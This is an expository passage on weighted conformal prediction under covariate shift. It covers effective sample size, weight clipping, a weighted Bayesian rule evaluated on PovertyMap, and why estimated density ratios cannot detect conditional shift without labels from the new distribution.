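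Fitting the training data exactly can cancel the effect of weights used in training, but it does not cancel the effect of the calibration weights, because q depends on them directly.

The drawback comes from the small effective sample. In the example, the interval at x = 2 depends on a single error. With 50 calibration examples in the same proportions, the calibration weights would add up to 50 but the rule would require 53.1, so the interval would be infinite. The interval is infinite whenever the new input has more than 10% of the total weight. An infinite interval amounts to withholding a prediction, though the score behind it measures a lack of comparable calibration data rather than the model's uncertainty.

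Lawal and colleagues tested weighting under milder shifts, where the training and test inputs overlap. On six datasets, unweighted conformalised quantile regression covered 91% of test values on average and 83% in the worst subgroup. Weighting raised these figures to 95% and 92% among the cases that received a finite interval, but 26% of cases received none. That share was 76% on a dataset with an effective sample of 7 calibration examples and at most 1% on those with more than 120. With exact ratios instead of estimated ones, 28% of cases still had no finite interval. The share was 98% where test inputs lay outside the training range.

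*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) simulates a more favourable case, in which the test inputs are up to 20% more or less spread out than the calibration inputs. Weighting restored the intended average coverage with 5 to 20 input variables. With 20 variables and the 20% wider spread, the effective sample size is still about 12% of the calibration set.

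Errors in the estimated ratios can reduce coverage. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026), the average loss of coverage is at most the mean absolute error of the estimated weights. If the weights average 1 and are off by 0.05 on average, coverage falls by at most five percentage points. But this error is hard to keep small when a few inputs have very large ratios. Wang and Goel therefore cap the ratio while estimating it, then aim for slightly higher coverage to compensate. For example, if one calibration input in a thousand has a ratio of 30 and the rest are just below 1, a cap of 10 removes 20/1000, or 2%, of the total weight. Aiming for 92% coverage instead of 90% is then enough to make up for the cap. *KMM-CP* (2026) also limits the weights, and reports coverage closer to the intended level when predicting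 molecular properties.

### A weighted test on PovertyMap

Even when average coverage is guaranteed, some calibration sets can give intervals that are too short. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, that the share of test values outside the intervals stays below 10% for at least 95% of calibration sets. Their method chooses q in three steps.

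1. Multiply each calibration weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Do the same for one extra case, which stands for the unseen test example and always counts as a miss.
2. For each possible q, compute the share of the total weight that belongs to misses.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the smallest q for which the share is at most 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

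The method uses the larger of q and the value from the ordinary weighted rule. When a few examples hold most of the weight, the share of misses varies more between repetitions, so the intervals become longer.

For the PovertyMap test, Lou and Luo held out one country at a time and calibrated a fixed wealth model on the others. They estimated the density ratios with a classifier applied to image representations, using data separate from the calibration and test data. They randomly split the data 200 times for each held-out country and model run. The results below cover 747 re-splits from nine countries.

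| Rule | Re-splits with over 10% misses | Average misses | Mean interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, unweighted | 29.0% | 8.8% | 1.53 |
| Statistical upper bound, unweighted | 26.4% | 8.5% | 1.54 |
| Weighted, controls only the average | 18.7% | 8.3% | 1.51 |
| Weighted Bayesian | 1.6% | 5.9% | 1.72 |

The weighted Bayesian rule exceeded the 10% limit far less often, but its intervals were 12% longer than those of the unweighted Bayesian rule. Part of the improvement may come from the extra length, since an unweighted rule with intervals of length 1.72 would also have exceeded the limit less often. The comparison does not include such a rule. The unweighted rules missed fewer than 10% of values on average, so the shift in these re-splits was not severe.

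Lou and Luo also kept only the more favourable re-splits. They discarded any in which the classifier separated the new country too easily from the others or the effective sample was below 5% of the calibration set, which left 747 of 2,600. The test provides no evidence that the intervals are reliable for the other 71%. The 747 are not independent either, since they come from nine countries and reuse the same images.

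The effect of the weights is clearer in a simulation with a stronger shift, where the test inputs came more often from a region with noisy values of y. An interval had to be at least 10.6 long to meet the 10% limit on misses. The unweighted Bayesian rule's intervals averaged 9.35 in length and exceeded the limit in 92.3% of trials. The weighted version's intervals averaged 13.41 and exceeded it in 5.0%. The rule that controls only the average share of misses kept that average at 9.5% but still exceeded the limit in 42.8% of trials.

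### What estimated weights cannot guarantee

Lou and Luo's theorem separates the sources of error. Apart from sampling error, the share of misses exceeds 10% by at most

Δ_w Δ_s + Δ_shift

Here Δ_w is the mean absolute error of the weights, and Δ_s is half the range of the miss rate across inputs, with q held fixed. If the weights are off by 0.4 on average and the miss rate varies from 5% to 25%, the first term is 0.4 × 0.1, or four percentage points. If the intervals missed equally often for every kind of input, this term would be zero even with bad weights.

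Measuring Δ_w requires the true ratio, and a bad estimate of that ratio may go unnoticed. In an image classification test, Lou and Luo gave the ratio classifier too little information to represent the shift. The estimated weights became nearly equal, so the effective sample size stayed at 80% of the calibration set, which was high enough not to suggest a problem. The limit was broken in 28.0% of trials, compared with 6.5% when the classifier had better information.

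In *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, Meghrazi and Li (2026) study a method that fixes the size of a prediction set and estimates how often it will miss. The estimate depends only on the share of the weight that belongs to missed calibration examples, so a ratio classifier that separates the two distributions better overall can still give a worse estimate if it gets that share wrong. Meghrazi and Li got more accurate estimates by computing the weights from the model's scores instead of from representations of the inputs.

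The other term, Δ_shift, is the change in the miss rate caused by a conditional shift, and no weighting of x can remove it. If the link between metal roofs and wealth reverses in the new country, the images may still look familiar, the weights may be nearly equal and the effective sample large, even though most intervals miss the true value. Lou and Luo conclude that detecting this failure requires labels from the new distribution.

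A small survey would be enough to detect a large drop in coverage. Among 50 villages chosen at random, 90% intervals should contain the true wealth of about 45, give or take two. If coverage had fallen to 75%, the expected number would be 37 or 38, low enough to notice. A fall to 87%, like the one on AssetWealth, would lower the expected number by only 1.5, which is too little to distinguish from chance.
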